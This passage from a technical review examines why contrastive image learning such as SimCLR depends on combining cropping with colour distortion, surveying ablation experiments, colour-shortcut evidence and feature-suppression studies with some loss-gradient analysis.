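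Colour also identifies matching crops only if different pictures have different colours. In a collection of tissue slides that all have the same pink and purple stain, crops have similar histograms whether they come from the same slide or different ones. Matching them by colour would require much finer distinctions, and colour distortion would have less of a shortcut to remove. ImageNet's photographs vary far more in colour, so their histograms are easier to tell apart.

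### Why colour distortion needs cropping

Colour distortion alone scored only 18.8% in the pairwise experiment, even though it changes the histogram directly. Without separate crops, both views have the same layout. If you lay a 7-by-7 grid over the picture and note whether each square is lighter or darker than the picture's average, you get 49 yes-or-no answers, and 13 independent ones would be enough to pick out the matching view. Changes in brightness and contrast preserve nearly all of these answers. Changes in hue and saturation may flip some, but there are far more answers than needed.

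Without cropping, the network can match two views even without tracking positions. Every edge in one view has a counterpart of the same length and direction in the other, so counting the vertical edges or measuring the amount of fine texture gives similar results for both. Cropping disrupts both the grid and the counts. A crop that covers a quarter of the picture makes everything in it twice as wide and tall, moves it to different squares and leaves out the other three quarters. The fox stays orange despite the change in its size and position.

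## How good is the evidence that colour is the cause?

Chen and colleagues offered the colour explanation as a guess, introducing it with "We conjecture" and writing that networks "may exploit this shortcut". Their histograms of two photographs show that the cue exists, but not that a network trained on crops uses it or that using it makes the features poor.

Later papers tend to state the colour explanation without hedging. *Colour augmentation for improved semi-supervised semantic segmentation* (2021) reports as a finding that, without strong colour augmentation, the network uses colour statistics as a shortcut. The better evidence comes from experiments that remove colour information in different ways, and from a few that test trained networks for colour information.

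### Jitter and greyscale separately

Chen and colleagues never removed jitter or greyscale on its own, but Grill, Strub and colleagues (2020) did in *Bootstrap Your Own Latent*, where they retrained SimCLR to compare it with their own method, BYOL. They trained each network for 300 passes through ImageNet, with augmentations on both views, and averaged each score over three runs. The best and worst runs rarely differed by much more than half a point. Their full recipe also includes solarisation, which inverts the brightest pixel values in some views.

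| Augmentations | SimCLR, linear evaluation |
|---|---|
| Full recipe | 67.9% |
| Full recipe without blur | 65.2% |
| Full recipe without jitter | 63.7% |
| Full recipe without greyscale | 61.9% |
| Full recipe without jitter or greyscale | 45.7% |
| Crop and colour distortion only | 64.2% |
| Crop and blur only | 41.7% |
| Crop only | 40.3% |

Removing jitter lowers accuracy by 4.2 points, and removing greyscale lowers it by 6.0. If their effects were independent, removing both should lower it by about 10 points, but the drop is 22.2. With both removed, adding back greyscale alone restores 18.0 points, and adding back jitter alone restores 16.2. Each can largely replace the other, which suggests that they solve the same problem. Both stop the two views of a picture from reliably having the same tint.

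The greyscale result also narrows down which colour cue is involved. A network trained with greyscale but without jitter could still match most crops by their brightness histograms, yet its features were nearly as good as those from the full recipe. If a histogram is the cause, it is probably a hue histogram, which Chen and colleagues' pooled plots hardly show.

Some overlap between the gains from jitter and greyscale was inevitable, so it doesn't by itself show that the two work in the same way. If their separate gains had simply added up, SimCLR would have reached 79.9%, well above the 76% or so that the same network reaches with labels.

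Blur is a useful comparison because it alters the picture but leaves its colours almost unchanged. Adding blur to cropping raises the score by 1.4 points, while adding colour distortion raises it by 23.9. These gains would be similar if any extra alteration helped equally. Chen and colleagues' pairwise experiment found a gain of 23.2 points from colour distortion, but it distorted only one view, so the gain might have depended on that design. The gain is about the same in the normal design, at 23.9 points, even though cropping alone scores higher there.

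Jitter and greyscale are not always interchangeable. Zini, Gomez-Villa and colleagues (2022), in *Planckian Jitter*, trained SimSiam on CIFAR-100, a set of 32-by-32-pixel photographs in 100 categories. Accuracy was 41.9% without any colour changes, 42.0% with jitter and 59.9% with jitter and greyscale, so jitter alone restored almost nothing. Changing only hue and saturation gave 32.5%, and changing only brightness and contrast gave 31.8%, both about 10 points worse than leaving the colours alone. The shortcut explanation doesn't predict that drop. On the somewhat larger pictures of Tiny ImageNet, the same three scores were 27.1%, 31.6% and 33.1%, so jitter alone restored three quarters of the loss, much as it did for Grill and colleagues. Zini and colleagues report one score per configuration, so chance may explain some of these differences, but probably not gaps of 10 points.

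### Removing colour with a Sobel filter

Sobel filtering, which keeps little but a picture's edges, was the second-best partner for cropping in the pairwise experiment, 10 points behind colour distortion. It removes tint more thoroughly than jitter does, so it should have helped at least as much as colour distortion if tint were the only problem. It may have done worse partly because it removes useful shading, and partly because the network had to match edge maps with ordinary photographs, which is an odd task.

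Older label-free methods provide a cleaner comparison because they gave the network edge maps throughout. Bojanowski and Joulin (2017), in *Unsupervised Learning by Predicting Noise*, assigned each picture a random target vector and trained the network to produce it, swapping targets between pictures whenever that improved the fit. Which pictures get similar targets therefore depends on the network's outputs. They used grey edge maps to avoid "trivial solutions like clustering according to colors" and wrote that this greatly improved the features, but they gave no score for colour input.

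For a network that learns from labels, the filter lowered ImageNet accuracy only from 59.7% to 57.4%. Edges therefore contain most of what a network needs to recognise objects. A network that does much worse with colour pictures than with edge maps has enough information, so something about the colour must be misleading it.

Other clustering methods had the same problem. *Deep Clustering for Unsupervised Learning of Visual Features* (2018) alternates between grouping pictures by their features and training the network to predict the groups. Most of the filters in the network's first layer responded only to colour when it was trained on colour photographs, but they acted as edge detectors when the photographs were Sobel-filtered first. *Invariant Information Clustering for Unsupervised Image Classification and Segmentation* (2018) also used Sobel filtering to discourage grouping by colour,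 even though its training already included random colour changes.

In *Unsupervised Pre-Training of Image Features on Non-Curated Data*, Caron, Bojanowski and colleagues (2019) measured the effect in DeeperCluster, a method that trains a network to predict both a picture's group and how far it has been rotated. Its only other augmentations were cropping and flipping, so much the same colour shortcut was available to it as to SimCLR without colour distortion. They trained it on unfiltered photographs, sampled 3,000 of the resulting groups and measured how much the pictures in each varied around the group's average colour. The groups were more uniform in colour than those made from the features of RotNet, a network trained only to predict rotation.

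Rotating a photograph leaves its colour histogram unchanged, so the histogram can't help RotNet with its task. If colour does harm by offering an easy solution, removing it should help DeeperCluster much more than RotNet. On a standard test of recognising everyday objects, removing colour with Sobel filtering raised DeeperCluster's score from 71.6 to 76.1 and RotNet's only from 69.8 to 70.4. However, DeeperCluster trained on 20 million pictures and RotNet on one million, which may also have affected the result.

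*Multi-Modal Deep Clustering* (2019) found a similar contrast within a single method. Sobel filtering improved the method's groups when the network learned only by clustering, but made them worse when the network also had to predict rotations. According to the paper, predicting rotations forces the network to attend to the object, and colour then becomes a useful extra clue. So colour seems to harm features when the network can use it instead of learning about objects, but not in every case.

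These methods group images or predict targets, whereas SimCLR identifies the matching view of an image among many negatives. Their results make the colour explanation for SimCLR more plausible, but they can't show how much of its 20-odd points is due to colour matching.

### A colour cue that nobody expected

Doersch, Gupta and Efros (2015) reported the best-documented colour shortcut from before SimCLR, which did not involve histograms, in *Unsupervised Visual Representation Learning by Context Prediction*. They trained a network to take two patches from a photograph and predict which of the eight positions around the first patch the second came from. They left a gap of about half a patch between the two so that the network couldn't rely on lines continuing across the border.

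For some photographs the network still found a shortcut. A camera lens bends different colours by slightly different amounts, an effect called chromatic aberration. In some cameras this shrinks one colour channel, usually green, towards the centre of the picture. The colour fringes in a patch therefore reveal where it lay relative to the lens, and the network can use the positions of both patches to work out their relative position. Doersch and colleagues confirmed that a network could work out a patch's absolute position. *Improvements to context based self-supervised learning* (2017) notes that the cue is imperfect, because lenses differ, and removes it by blurring the colour.

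Two crops of one photograph come from the same camera and lens, so aberration or the camera's characteristic tint could also help a network match them. Colour distortion would disturb these cues as well as the colour histogram, so an improvement after adding it doesn't show which cues the network had been using.

### Looking for colour in trained networks

The most direct way to find out whether a network relies on colour is to change the colours after training. Zini and colleagues did this with two networks trained on ImageNet, one with standard jitter and greyscale and the other with Planckian jitter. Planckian jitter is milder. It imitates the change from warm, orange light to cold, blue light, with small changes in brightness and contrast. Two views of an image then differ in tint, as a scene does between noon and dusk, without unrealistic changes such as purple leaves. They trained a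 linear classifier on each network's features to recognise 102 kinds of flower, then tested it on colour and grey pictures.

| Colour changes during training | Flowers in colour | Flowers in grey |
|---|---|---|
| Standard jitter and greyscale | 92.7% | 89.5% |
| Planckian jitter | 89.0% | 21.4% |

The network with standard distortion hardly needed colour, while the Planckian network performed very poorly without it. When Zini and colleagues blurred fine detail by shrinking the pictures to 64 pixels and enlarging them again, the standard network did worse, falling to 49.2% while the Planckian network fell only to 70.1%. They also found that the standard network had far fewer units in its last layer that respond much more strongly to colour pictures than to grey versions.

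This is good evidence that the strength of the colour changes determines how much the features depend on colour. But the networks used SimSiam, and even the mild version altered the colours, so it isn't a test of SimCLR with cropping alone. Colour is also a sensible cue to use for flowers. Only the standard network's training included grey pictures, which probably accounts for part of the gap.

Zini and colleagues trained SimCLR on CIFAR-100 with standard colour distortion and with Planckian jitter, which lets the features keep more colour. Switching to Planckian jitter lowered accuracy on CIFAR-100's general categories from 57.0% to 47.8% but raised accuracy on small pictures of flowers from 35.3% to 45.0%. If the stronger, standard distortion simply made training more effective overall, it should have produced the higher score on both.

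Standard distortion doesn't remove colour completely. Chen and colleagues' tests of the projection head showed that even z nearly always indicates whether a view is grey, though it could do so without recording which colours the object has. It is still odd that z keeps this information, because views are converted to grey at random, so it doesn't help in finding a view's partner. By contrast, a network using z could barely predict whether a view had been given random noise (59.6%, where guessing gives 50%). Perhaps z keeps some information about hue because it helps to match the 64% of pairs in which both views are in colour, and a grey view stands out because that information is missing.

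*The Influences of Color and Shape Features in Visual Contrastive Learning* compared contrastive networks trained with the usual colour distortion to a network trained on labels. For each test picture from CIFAR-10, a collection of tiny photographs in ten categories, it found the four pictures with the most similar features and measured how far their hue histograms were from the test picture's. The average distance was 28.6 for SimCLR and 33.2 for the supervised network, so SimCLR's matches were closer in hue. The paper concludes that contrastive features depend more on colour than supervised features do.

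The choice of pictures weakens that conclusion considerably. The measurement used only 265 pictures, chosen because three contrastive networks all made the same mistake on them and the supervised network got them right. Many of those mistakes seemed to come from confusing colours, such as calling a brown plane a horse, so a random sample might show a much smaller difference. Another test in the same paper suggests the opposite conclusion. Converting the test pictures to grey lowered SimCLR's accuracy by 4.4 points and the supervised network's by 5.4. Features can keep colour and place similarly coloured pictures close together even if the classifier doesn't rely much on colour.

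### What else could explain the gain?

The removal experiments show that changing colours matters a great deal, and that changing tint seems to matter most, but several explanations remain possible. Colour distortion might help mainly by giving the network more varied pictures, as some later researchers argue. Or the network trained only with cropping might match crops using a colour cue other than the histogram, such as the average tint or traces of the lens.

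Alternatively, the crop-only network may learn about shapes but arrange its features largely by colour. Most ImageNet categories include objects of many colours, so features that ignore colour suit the linear test better. Colour distortion would then improve the arrangement of the features without stopping any shortcut. Supervised networks gain little from colour distortion, but that doesn't rule out this explanation, since they can learn from the labels which colours to ignore. Experiments that deliberately put competing features into the same pictures give more direct evidence. *Can contrastive learning avoid shortcut solutions?* (2021) cites such experiments, in which contrastive training suppressed some of the features.

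An experiment could separate these explanations by independently controlling whether a picture's two views share their colours and how varied the colours are during training. Ordinary colour distortion changes both at once. The experiment would need four networks that differ only in how they treat colour after cropping.

| Treatment after cropping | Can colour identify the partner? | Are the training colours more varied? |
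|---|---|---|
| None | Yes | No |
| The same jitter for every view in a batch, redrawn for the next batch | Yes | Yes |
| Every view recoloured to one fixed histogram | Hardly | No |
| Separate jitter for each view | Unreliably | Yes |

The shared jitter has to be the same for the whole batch, because a different jitter for each pair would itself mark the two views as partners. If matching by colour is the problem, the networks with a fixed histogram and with separate jitter should learn much better features than the other two. If variety is what helps, the two networks with jitter should do best. Each network would need several runs, and the linear classifier should be given pictures treated as they were in training, so that unfamiliar colours don't skew the comparison.

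Training a fifth network on views all shifted to the same average colour could test whether the cue is as detailed as a histogram. The shift would leave the rest of the histogram roughly unchanged, so if it restored most of the accuracy, the shortcut was probably to match views by overall tint.

Training a classifier with several layers on the crop-only network's frozen features could test whether that network had learned about objects. If the classifier closed most of the gap with the fully trained SimCLR network, the crop-only network had learned a good deal about objects, but in a form that a linear classifier can't use. If the gap remained, the information was probably missing.

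The experimenters could also test cases where colour and content imply different matches. They could give the crop-only network a crop of the orange fox from the earlier example and two possible matches: another crop of the fox, recoloured with the boat's blues and greys, and a crop of the boat, recoloured with the fox's orange. If the network matches by colour histogram, it should choose the boat.

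## Why does an easy shared signal stop the network learning the harder one?

Two crops of a photograph usually share colours and show the same object, and a network could in principle use both to match them. *Feature suppression* is the failure to learn one shared feature because an easier one already satisfies the training loss. Chen, Luo and Li studied it by adding artificial signals to pictures, which let them control how much information the easy feature carried. The gradient of the contrastive loss makes their results easier to follow.

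### The pull fades once any cue works

Training changes each weight in the network according to the gradient, the rate at which the loss changes with that weight. For a view i with partner j, let p be the probability that the loss formula gives to the partner, and p_k the probability it gives to negative k. The loss is −log p, and it changes with the similarities at these rates:

$$\frac{\partial \ell}{\partial\,\mathrm{sim}(z_i,z_j)}=-\frac{1-p}{\tau},\qquad \frac{\partial \ell}{\partial\,\mathrm{sim}(z_i,z_k)}=\frac{p_k}{\tau}$$

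The first rate is the pull towards the partner, and the second is the push away from a negative. Chen and colleagues give the same factors in the SimCLR paper, where they compare NT-Xent with other losses. The negatives' probabilities add up to 1 − p, so the total strength of the pushes equals that of the pull, and both shrink towards zero as p approaches 1.

At the start of training, p is about 1 in 8,191 and the factor 1 − p is almost 1. By the time p reaches 0.99, the factor is 0.01. The factor is the same whether the network recognised the partner by the shape of an ear or by a shade of orange. The loss reaches every weight through these similarities, including the weights that could learn to detect ears, so a pair that the network already matches by colour contributes very little to learning anything else.

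In the earlier example of the fox and the boat, a three-bin histogram gave the true partner 99% of the probability, so the pull was at 1% of its full strength. After the hue rotation, the partner had only 33%, and the pull was more than 60 times as strong.

The easy feature therefore suppresses the harder one only if the network learns it sooner and it is nearly enough on its own to solve the task. If colour only narrowed the choice to a hundred candidates, p would stay near 0.01, and learning about foxes could still lower the loss a lot.

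A small gradient alone doesn't stop training, though. SimCLR uses the LARS optimiser, which sets the size of each layer's step mostly by the size of that layer's weights, so it largely cancels any shrinkage in the gradient that affects all the views equally. The pairs that the network still gets wrong then determine the direction of the step. If it gets almost none wrong, it can reduce the remaining loss by sharpening the colour cue, which is probably easier than starting to learn a new feature.

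### How much information is enough?

Suppose every picture carries a random code of b bits, which both of its views keep, and the encoder reads the code perfectly but nothing else. A negative has the same code as a given view with probability 1/2^b. In a batch of N pictures, about 2(N−1)/2^b negatives therefore tie with the partner, and the partner shares the probability equally with them. If the other negatives add nothing to the sum in the loss formula, the remaining loss is

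$$\ell\approx\log\left(1+\frac{2(N-1)}{2^b}\right)$$

For a batch of 1,024 pictures this gives the following values, with the loss in nats, the unit that goes with natural logarithms.

| Shared bits, b | Tied negatives | Partner's probability, p | Remaining loss | Strength of the pull, 1 − p |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2,046 | 0.0005 | 7.6 | 0.9995 |
| 5 | 64 | 0.015 | 4.2 | 0.98 |
| 10 | 2.0 | 0.33 | 1.1 | 0.67 |
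| 15 | 0.06 | 0.94 | 0.06 | 0.06 |

Each of the first few bits halves the number of ties and lowers the loss by about 0.7. After about 11 bits there are hardly any ties left, so further bits barely lower the loss, whatever they describe. A network that already has 15 bits from a worthless code therefore gains almost nothing by learning more.

The calculation is idealised because it uses the expected number of ties, whereas the real number varies from view to view. At 15 bits, about 97% of views have no tied negative. Allowing for this variation lowers the average loss from 1.1 to about 0.9 at 10 bits and from 0.06 to about 0.03 at 15, so the loss approaches zero at slightly fewer bits than in the table.

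It also ignores that the temperature sets a minimum loss. Thousands of pictures can't all point away from one another, so at best the network can keep them at roughly right angles on average. The untied negatives then add practically nothing to the loss at a temperature of 0.05, but at 0.2 they keep it above about 2.7, however much the network learns. Five shared bits bring the loss down to about 4.4 and ten bring it to 2.8, so further learning can lower it by only 0.1.

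In that last case the factor 1 − p is still large, because the negatives collectively hold most of the probability. Learning stops instead because the partner already points in the same direction as the view and can't get any closer, while the pushes from evenly spread negatives cancel out. At a higher temperature, an easy signal therefore needs fewer bits to use up the available reward.

The benefit of a larger batch grows very slowly. The number of ties depends on the ratio of N to 2^b, so the batch size must double with each additional bit in the easy signal to leave the same loss. Keeping two tied negatives takes about 1,000 pictures at 10 bits, a million at 20 and a billion at 30. ImageNet contains far fewer than a billion pictures.

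Chen, Luo and Li reached the same conclusion by experiment. They split the NT-Xent loss into one part that rewards agreement between partners and another that rewards spreading out the outputs, then trained a network on the second part alone. Their images consisted only of constant channels of zeros and ones, so they knew exactly how many bits the network could encode. The loss stopped improving after the network had encoded a few bits. The point where it levelled off depended on the batch size and temperature, and encoding more bits required exponentially larger batches.

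### Random bits added to the picture

To build their *RandBit* datasets, Chen, Luo and Li drew a random whole number for each picture and wrote it in binary. They added one channel per binary digit to the usual red, green and blue channels, and set every pixel in that channel to the digit's value. They applied SimCLR's augmentations only to the three colour channels, so both views of a picture carried the same number, which was unrelated to what the picture showed.

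They did this first with MNIST, a collection of small pictures of handwritten digits. Accuracy in linear evaluation fell quickly once they added a few bits, at temperatures from 0.05 to 0.2 and batch sizes from 128 to 1,024. The drop was just as severe on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet. On CIFAR-10, fewer than 15 bits were enough to make the network ignore the colour channels completely. The signal held slightly less information than that, because some pictures were randomly assigned the same number.

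The saturation formula roughly predicts the collapse in accuracy by the time the shared signal reaches 15 bits, but the earlier decline is harder to explain. After 5 bits, a batch of 1,024 should still leave a loss of about 4.2 and a pull at almost full strength, which should be enough to make the network learn the digits as well. The temperature floor explains some of the discrepancy, but it is negligible at a temperature of 0.05. Something besides a shortage of loss must make the network slow to learn a second feature.

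The network's output may be too small to hold both signals. Xue, Joshi and colleagues (2023), in *Which Features are Learnt by Contrastive Learning?*, reran the RandBit experiment with networks of different widths, and the wider networks also had larger outputs. With one random bit added to CIFAR-100, accuracy on the 100 categories was 11.7% for the narrowest network, 34.1% for one 16 times as wide and 38.5% for one 32 times as wide. Wider networks usually learn better features anyway, so less suppression of the harder signal may explain only part of the gain. In their MNIST runs, a larger output helped when there were few bits, but not when there were 15.

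The same random bits had little effect on a variational autoencoder, a network that compresses each picture into a short code and learns to rebuild the picture from it. Encoding the random number helps it rebuild the extra channels but not the pixels of a handwritten 7, so the error in those pixels remains until the code also describes the digit. A contrastive network only has to tell pictures apart, and the random number alone can be enough for that.

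In *Zero-Flow Encoders*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) found a similar contrast with a signal inside the picture itself. They covered a ninth of each picture, in the top left corner, with random pixels that were different for every picture. SimCLR's accuracy fell to the level of guessing, from 70.2% to 10.0% on STL-10, a set of photographs in ten categories, and from 15.3% to 0.1% on ImageNet. Its accuracy was low even without the patch because the encoder had only three convolutional layers. They also trained a masked autoencoder, which learns to fill in hidden parts of a picture. Its accuracy barely changed, going from 55.5% to 56.1% on STL-10 and from 8.3% to 8.1% on ImageNet. The masked autoencoder used a different and more powerful kind of network, so the scores don't compare the two methods fairly, but each method's change from its own score without the patch is informative.

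### Digits pasted onto photographs

The random bits were not augmented, which made them unusually reliable. In *DigitOnImageNet*, Chen, Luo and Li used a signal that had to survive the standard augmentations. They assigned a handwritten MNIST digit to each ImageNet photograph and pasted nine copies of it at fixed places, so that a crop would usually contain at least part of one. They then applied cropping and colour distortion. A network that learned everything the two views shared would recognise both the digit and the object in the photograph.

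The number of different handwritten digits used across the whole dataset, from one to 60,000, controlled the strength of the signal. If every photograph has the same digit, the digit can't help the network tell them apart. With 8 different digits, the digit carries at most 3 bits of information, and with 60,000 it carries at most almost 16.

As the number of different digits grew, SimCLR's features became better at recognising digits and much worse at recognising ImageNet objects, at all three temperatures tested. The accuracy of a supervised network trained on the same altered photographs with the ImageNet labels hardly changed. The objects were therefore still visible enough to learn from, and SimCLR did worse because it could match images by their digits and relied less on the objects.

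The digit signal is closer to the colour histogram than RandBit is, because the network had to do some work to recognise the digit and the signal passed through the same crops as the photograph. The digit example also shows that SimCLR's usual colour distortion protects only against signals it disrupts, since changing the hue of a 7 leaves its outline intact.

### A large digit beside a small one

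In the third experiment, *MultiDigits*, the competing features were of exactly the same kind. Chen, Luo and Li placed two MNIST digits at random on a canvas of 112 by 112 pixels. They kept one digit 20 pixels wide and increased the width of the other from 20 pixels to 80. They trained a ResNet-18, which is smaller than the ResNet-50, with random cropping as the augmentation and a batch size of 1,024. For the linear test, they put a single digit on the canvas. The table gives the percentage accuracy on the 20-pixel digit.

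| Width of the other digit, in pixels | Supervised | SimCLR, τ = 0.05 | SimCLR, τ = 0.2 | Untrained network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 99.1 | 97.8 | 98.7 | 16.5 |
| 30 | 99.2 | 97.6 | 98.8 | 16.7 |
| 40 | 99.2 | 96.2 | 98.3 | 16.6 |
| 50 | 99.2 | 96.5 | 87.5 | 16.6 |
| 60 | 99.1 | 88.5 | 24.9 | 16.6 |
| 70 | 99.1 | 74.5 | 19.8 | 16.9 |
| 80 | 99.0 | 39.9 | 20.3 | 16.5 |

Lowering the temperature to 0.2 delays the fall in SimCLR's accuracy on the small digit but doesn't prevent it. Accuracy stays almost perfect until the large digit is about twice as wide as the small one, then drops steeply to 20.3%, not far above the 16.5% of an untrained network. Accuracy on the large digit stays above 97% throughout.

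A small digit is a less reliable cue than a large one even without a competing digit, because a random crop can easily miss it. But the small digit's size and its chance of appearing in both crops were the same in every run, and only the other digit's size changed. A larger digit must also have covered the small one more often, but the supervised network still learned to recognise the small digit, so it must have been visible in enough examples.

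Having several features in a picture isn't enough to cause suppression. When Chen, Luo and Li placed digits that were all 28 pixels wide on the same canvas, SimCLR's accuracy was about 99% with either one digit or eight. When the digits are the same size, no single one is the dominant cue, and no particular digit is certain to appear in both crops.

### What temperature, batch size and the form of the loss change

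Chen, Luo and Li found that changing the batch size or the depth of the projection head made almost no difference to the balance between digits and objects in DigitOnImageNet. In RandBit, increasing the batch size from 128 to 1,024 should make up for only three extra bits, since that doubles it three times. MoCo's long queue of negatives didn't avoid the problem either.

They also replaced the spreading part of NT-Xent with a penalty on the difference between the distribution of the outputs and a chosen target, such as a normal distribution or an even spread over a sphere. On ordinary pictures, these versions learned features about as good as NT-Xent's when the projection head was deep enough. On RandBit they failed in the same way, so the problem doesn't come from one particular loss formula. Encoding a random number that both views share keeps all of these losses low, because it makes partners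 agree and keeps different pictures apart.

A lower temperature helped a little with RandBit, but it gave worse features when there were no extra bits. *Can contrastive learning avoid shortcut solutions?* found a clearer trade-off using SimCLR with a ResNet-18 on Trifeature, a set of artificial images that vary in colour, shape and texture, with ten possible values of each. At high temperatures the features recorded colour well but shape and texture badly, while at low temperatures they recorded shape and texture well but colour less well.

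The paper explains this by the effect of a low temperature, which concentrates the loss on the negatives most similar to a view. If the network matches by colour, those negatives are pictures of the same colour, and telling them apart takes shape or texture. The paper also proves, for an idealised version of the loss, that when a view's partner and all the negatives share a feature, the best encoder drops that feature. Concentrating on same-coloured negatives therefore encourages the network to learn shape, but also to discard colour. Tuning the temperature changes which feature the network suppresses, and the paper proposes a modified loss.

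Across 33 encoders trained on Trifeature with different settings, a lower loss went with fewer errors in reading colour but more errors in reading shape and texture. Because the settings also varied, this correlation doesn't prove that reducing the loss caused the extra errors. It does show that a low loss doesn't mean the network has learned everything the views share.

A mathematical result in the same paper suggests that even unlimited negatives wouldn't solve the problem. If the features are independent and each one varies evenly over a sphere of the same dimension as z, an encoder could copy one feature into z and ignore the others. The two views would then agree exactly and the outputs would be perfectly spread, which gives the best possible score. A different encoder that preserves the ignored feature can reach the same score, so which of the two the network learns depends on how training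 proceeds.

Real features don't fill the output so neatly. A colour histogram that both crops distort can't match pictures perfectly, and adding object features to it could lower the loss further. The proof still removes one possible objection to the RandBit results, that the networks hadn't trained long enough to reach the best solution, because even the best solution may leave a feature out.

### How closely do these signals resemble colour?

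Chen, Luo and Li acknowledge that many of their datasets aren't fully realistic, and say that competing features are very hard to control in large collections of real photographs. They worked mostly with methods that use negatives. They expected other methods to behave similarly, and a preliminary test of BYOL on RandBit was consistent with this, but they left further testing to later work.

The random bits are always identical in both views, whereas cropping sometimes leaves the two views with different colour histograms. Those pairs keep producing a high loss and large gradients, so there is always some pressure on the network to learn more than colour. This may be why colour only partly suppresses the learning of other features. With cropping alone, Grill and colleagues' SimCLR network still scored 40.3% on ImageNet, far above the chance level to which the random patches reduced SimCLR.

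Audio research offers better evidence from realistic data. In *Discriminative Axis, Not Data Volume*, Tonmoy (2026) trained a network contrastively to match sound clips with their captions. Adding a large amount of speech raised its accuracy at spotting spoken keywords from 13.3% to 89.4%, but lowered its accuracy at recognising the speaker's emotion from 34.8% to 21.1%. Tonmoy then tried to restore the accuracy on emotion by adding two further datasets.

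The larger dataset had 29,428 clips, with captions that all mentioned an emotion or a sound such as laughter. It made no difference to emotion recognition, because the captions also mentioned ducks, trains and rain, which were enough to identify the right clip. The smaller dataset had 7,442 clips of actors speaking the same twelve sentences in different emotional tones. With the words held nearly constant, the network had to use the tone of voice, and its accuracy on emotion rose to 50.8% after a short round of training.

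The two collections differed in many other ways, so Tonmoy also kept the audio the same and reduced the captions until they differed mainly in emotion. Accuracy on emotion rose by 8.9 points, averaged over three runs, and keyword accuracy fell. Here the network matched sounds with text rather than one crop with another, but the same principle applies, because it learned emotion when it needed emotion to find the match.

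### Suppression and collapse

Feature suppression is harder to detect from the loss than total collapse, in which the network gives every image the same output. Negatives prevent collapse, but if it happened, the contrastive loss would stay at chance level, about 7.6 for a batch of 1,024. Under suppression, outputs vary a great deal between images, and the two views of each image get similar outputs. The loss is therefore low, and someone watching it could easily mistake suppression for successful training.

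A linear classifier's accuracy doesn't always distinguish a network that has learned only the easy signal from one that gives every image the same output. In Wang and colleagues' experiment, SimCLR scored exactly at the guessing level on both datasets, as a constant output would. But when they trained a second network to reconstruct pictures from SimCLR's features, it could reproduce the random patch and almost nothing else, so the features had kept detailed information about the patch.

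In an intermediate failure called dimensional collapse, the outputs vary but use only some of the available dimensions. *Fisher Contrastive Learning to Mitigate Feature Suppression* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) treats it as related to suppression but distinct. A network could use all 128 dimensions of z to record fine differences in colour and still omit shape, or it could record both colour and shape in only a few dimensions.

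Their formal definition of suppression starts with a list of features that someone wants the network to keep. For each feature, it measures the average squared error of the best linear prediction from the network's output. If the error is above zero for at least one feature, the network suppresses features relative to that list. This definition is easy to apply but very broad. Almost any real network meets it, because almost any has some error, and so does a network with a constant output. The definition also doesn't require an easier feature to be responsible.

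*Can contrastive learning avoid shortcut solutions?* uses a much stricter definition, under which an encoder suppresses a feature if changing that feature leaves the encoder's output distribution exactly the same. By this definition, a network that identifies the small digit slightly better than chance hasn't suppressed it. Meeting either definition would not show that colour had suppressed object class in SimCLR. That requires comparing training with and without the colour cue, as in MultiDigits, where only the competing digit changed.

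### What makes a signal easy?

Ease can explain why networks learn colour first only if it is measured independently of the order in which they learn features. Otherwise the explanation is circular. *Deciphering Shortcut Learning from an Evolutionary Game Theory Perspective* (2026) notes that researchers still have no agreed formal definition of a shortcut feature, and argues that any definition has to compare one feature with another.

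The simplest independent measure of how easy a signal is uses the network before training. *Can contrastive learning avoid shortcut solutions?* calls colour easy in Trifeature because a linear classifier can predict it accurately from the output of an encoder with random weights. That makes sense for a picture's average colour, since random filters followed by averaging preserve much of it. There is a similar hint in MultiDigits, where an untrained network recognises a digit 20 pixels wide 16.5% of the time and one 80 pixels wide 29.0% of the time, and SimCLR learns the larger digit.

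Xue and colleagues instead define ease by how strongly a feature distinguishes the examples, measured by its variance in the data. They analysed a network that only multiplies its input by a matrix, trained with a close relative of the contrastive loss. If the output has too few dimensions for all the features, some solutions with the lowest possible loss still keep the object's class. But the solution with the smallest weights keeps only the features with the largest variance, and drops the class entirely if it isn't among them.

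They then trained this simple network by gradient descent while gradually increasing the variance of an irrelevant feature. As the theory predicts, the network lost the class feature once the irrelevant one had the larger variance. They knew both variances before training, so this was a real prediction. It is less certain how far the theory extends to SimCLR, because nobody has settled whether gradient descent always favors small weights with this kind of loss, and because a deep network can take a feature that varies little in the pixels and make it vary a lot in its output.

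*Whence the Voice?* (2026) applies the idea to networks that learn to locate sound sources in a picture. When there are two sources, it measures how easy each is to learn by how similar the sound and the matching part of the picture are at the start of training. The paper proves that the source with the higher initial similarity comes to dominate, and that the way its method selects regions makes this effect stronger than in ordinary contrastive learning.

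Tonmoy's measure depends only on the data. In batches of 128 captions from the acted sentences, 55.6% of clips had a negative with exactly the same caption, compared with 3.8% in the larger collection that didn't teach emotion. This measures whether the network can do without a feature, which is separate from how quickly the network could learn that feature. Both matter for suppression, as the gradient shows. Tonmoy compared only four collections, so the statistic may predict less well on others.

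More general measures of simplicity come mainly from supervised learning. *A Modern Look at Simplicity Bias in Image Classification Tasks* (2025) criticises earlier measures for relying on specially built datasets and on the network's own performance, and proposes one based on frequency. Marty, Elmoznino and colleagues (2026), in *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias*, add the number of bits needed to describe a rule to the number needed to describe the data given that rule. A simple rule gives the smaller total when there is little data, but a more complicated one can do so when there is more. On a partly artificial benchmark, networks switched between features in the same order as the best possible compressor.

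None of these studies compares how easily colour histograms and object class can be predicted from ImageNet crops. The untrained-network test would do this with little compute, using a ResNet-50 with random weights and two linear readouts, one predicting a crop's colour histogram and the other its category. Colour would almost certainly be far easier to predict. A more demanding test would repeat this for several cues, such as average tint, brightness and texture, and check whether how easy they are to predict determines which ones a network trained with cropping as the only augmentation learns first.

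## What does theory say about combining cropping with colour distortion?

Feature suppression depends on how training proceeds, but most mathematical work on augmentation does not model training. It starts from the augmentations and derives what information the best possible network would keep, or how well a classifier could do with a network's features. Both approaches help explain why crops and colour distortion work so well together, but neither fully explains why a network trained on crops alone learns poor features.

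### Content and style

In *Self-Supervised Learning with Data Augmentations Provably Isolates Content from Style*, von Kügelgen, Sharma and colleagues (2021) treat a picture as the product of hidden factors, such as an object's shape, position and colour. They define a picture's *content* as the factors that all its views share, and its *style* as the factors that augmentation may change. If f is the process that turns factors into pixels, a picture with content c and style s is f(c, s). An augmented view of it is f(c, s̃), with the same content and a new style s̃.

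They then consider a network g that minimises

$$\mathbb{E}\,\|g(x)-g(\tilde x)\|^2-H(g(x))$$

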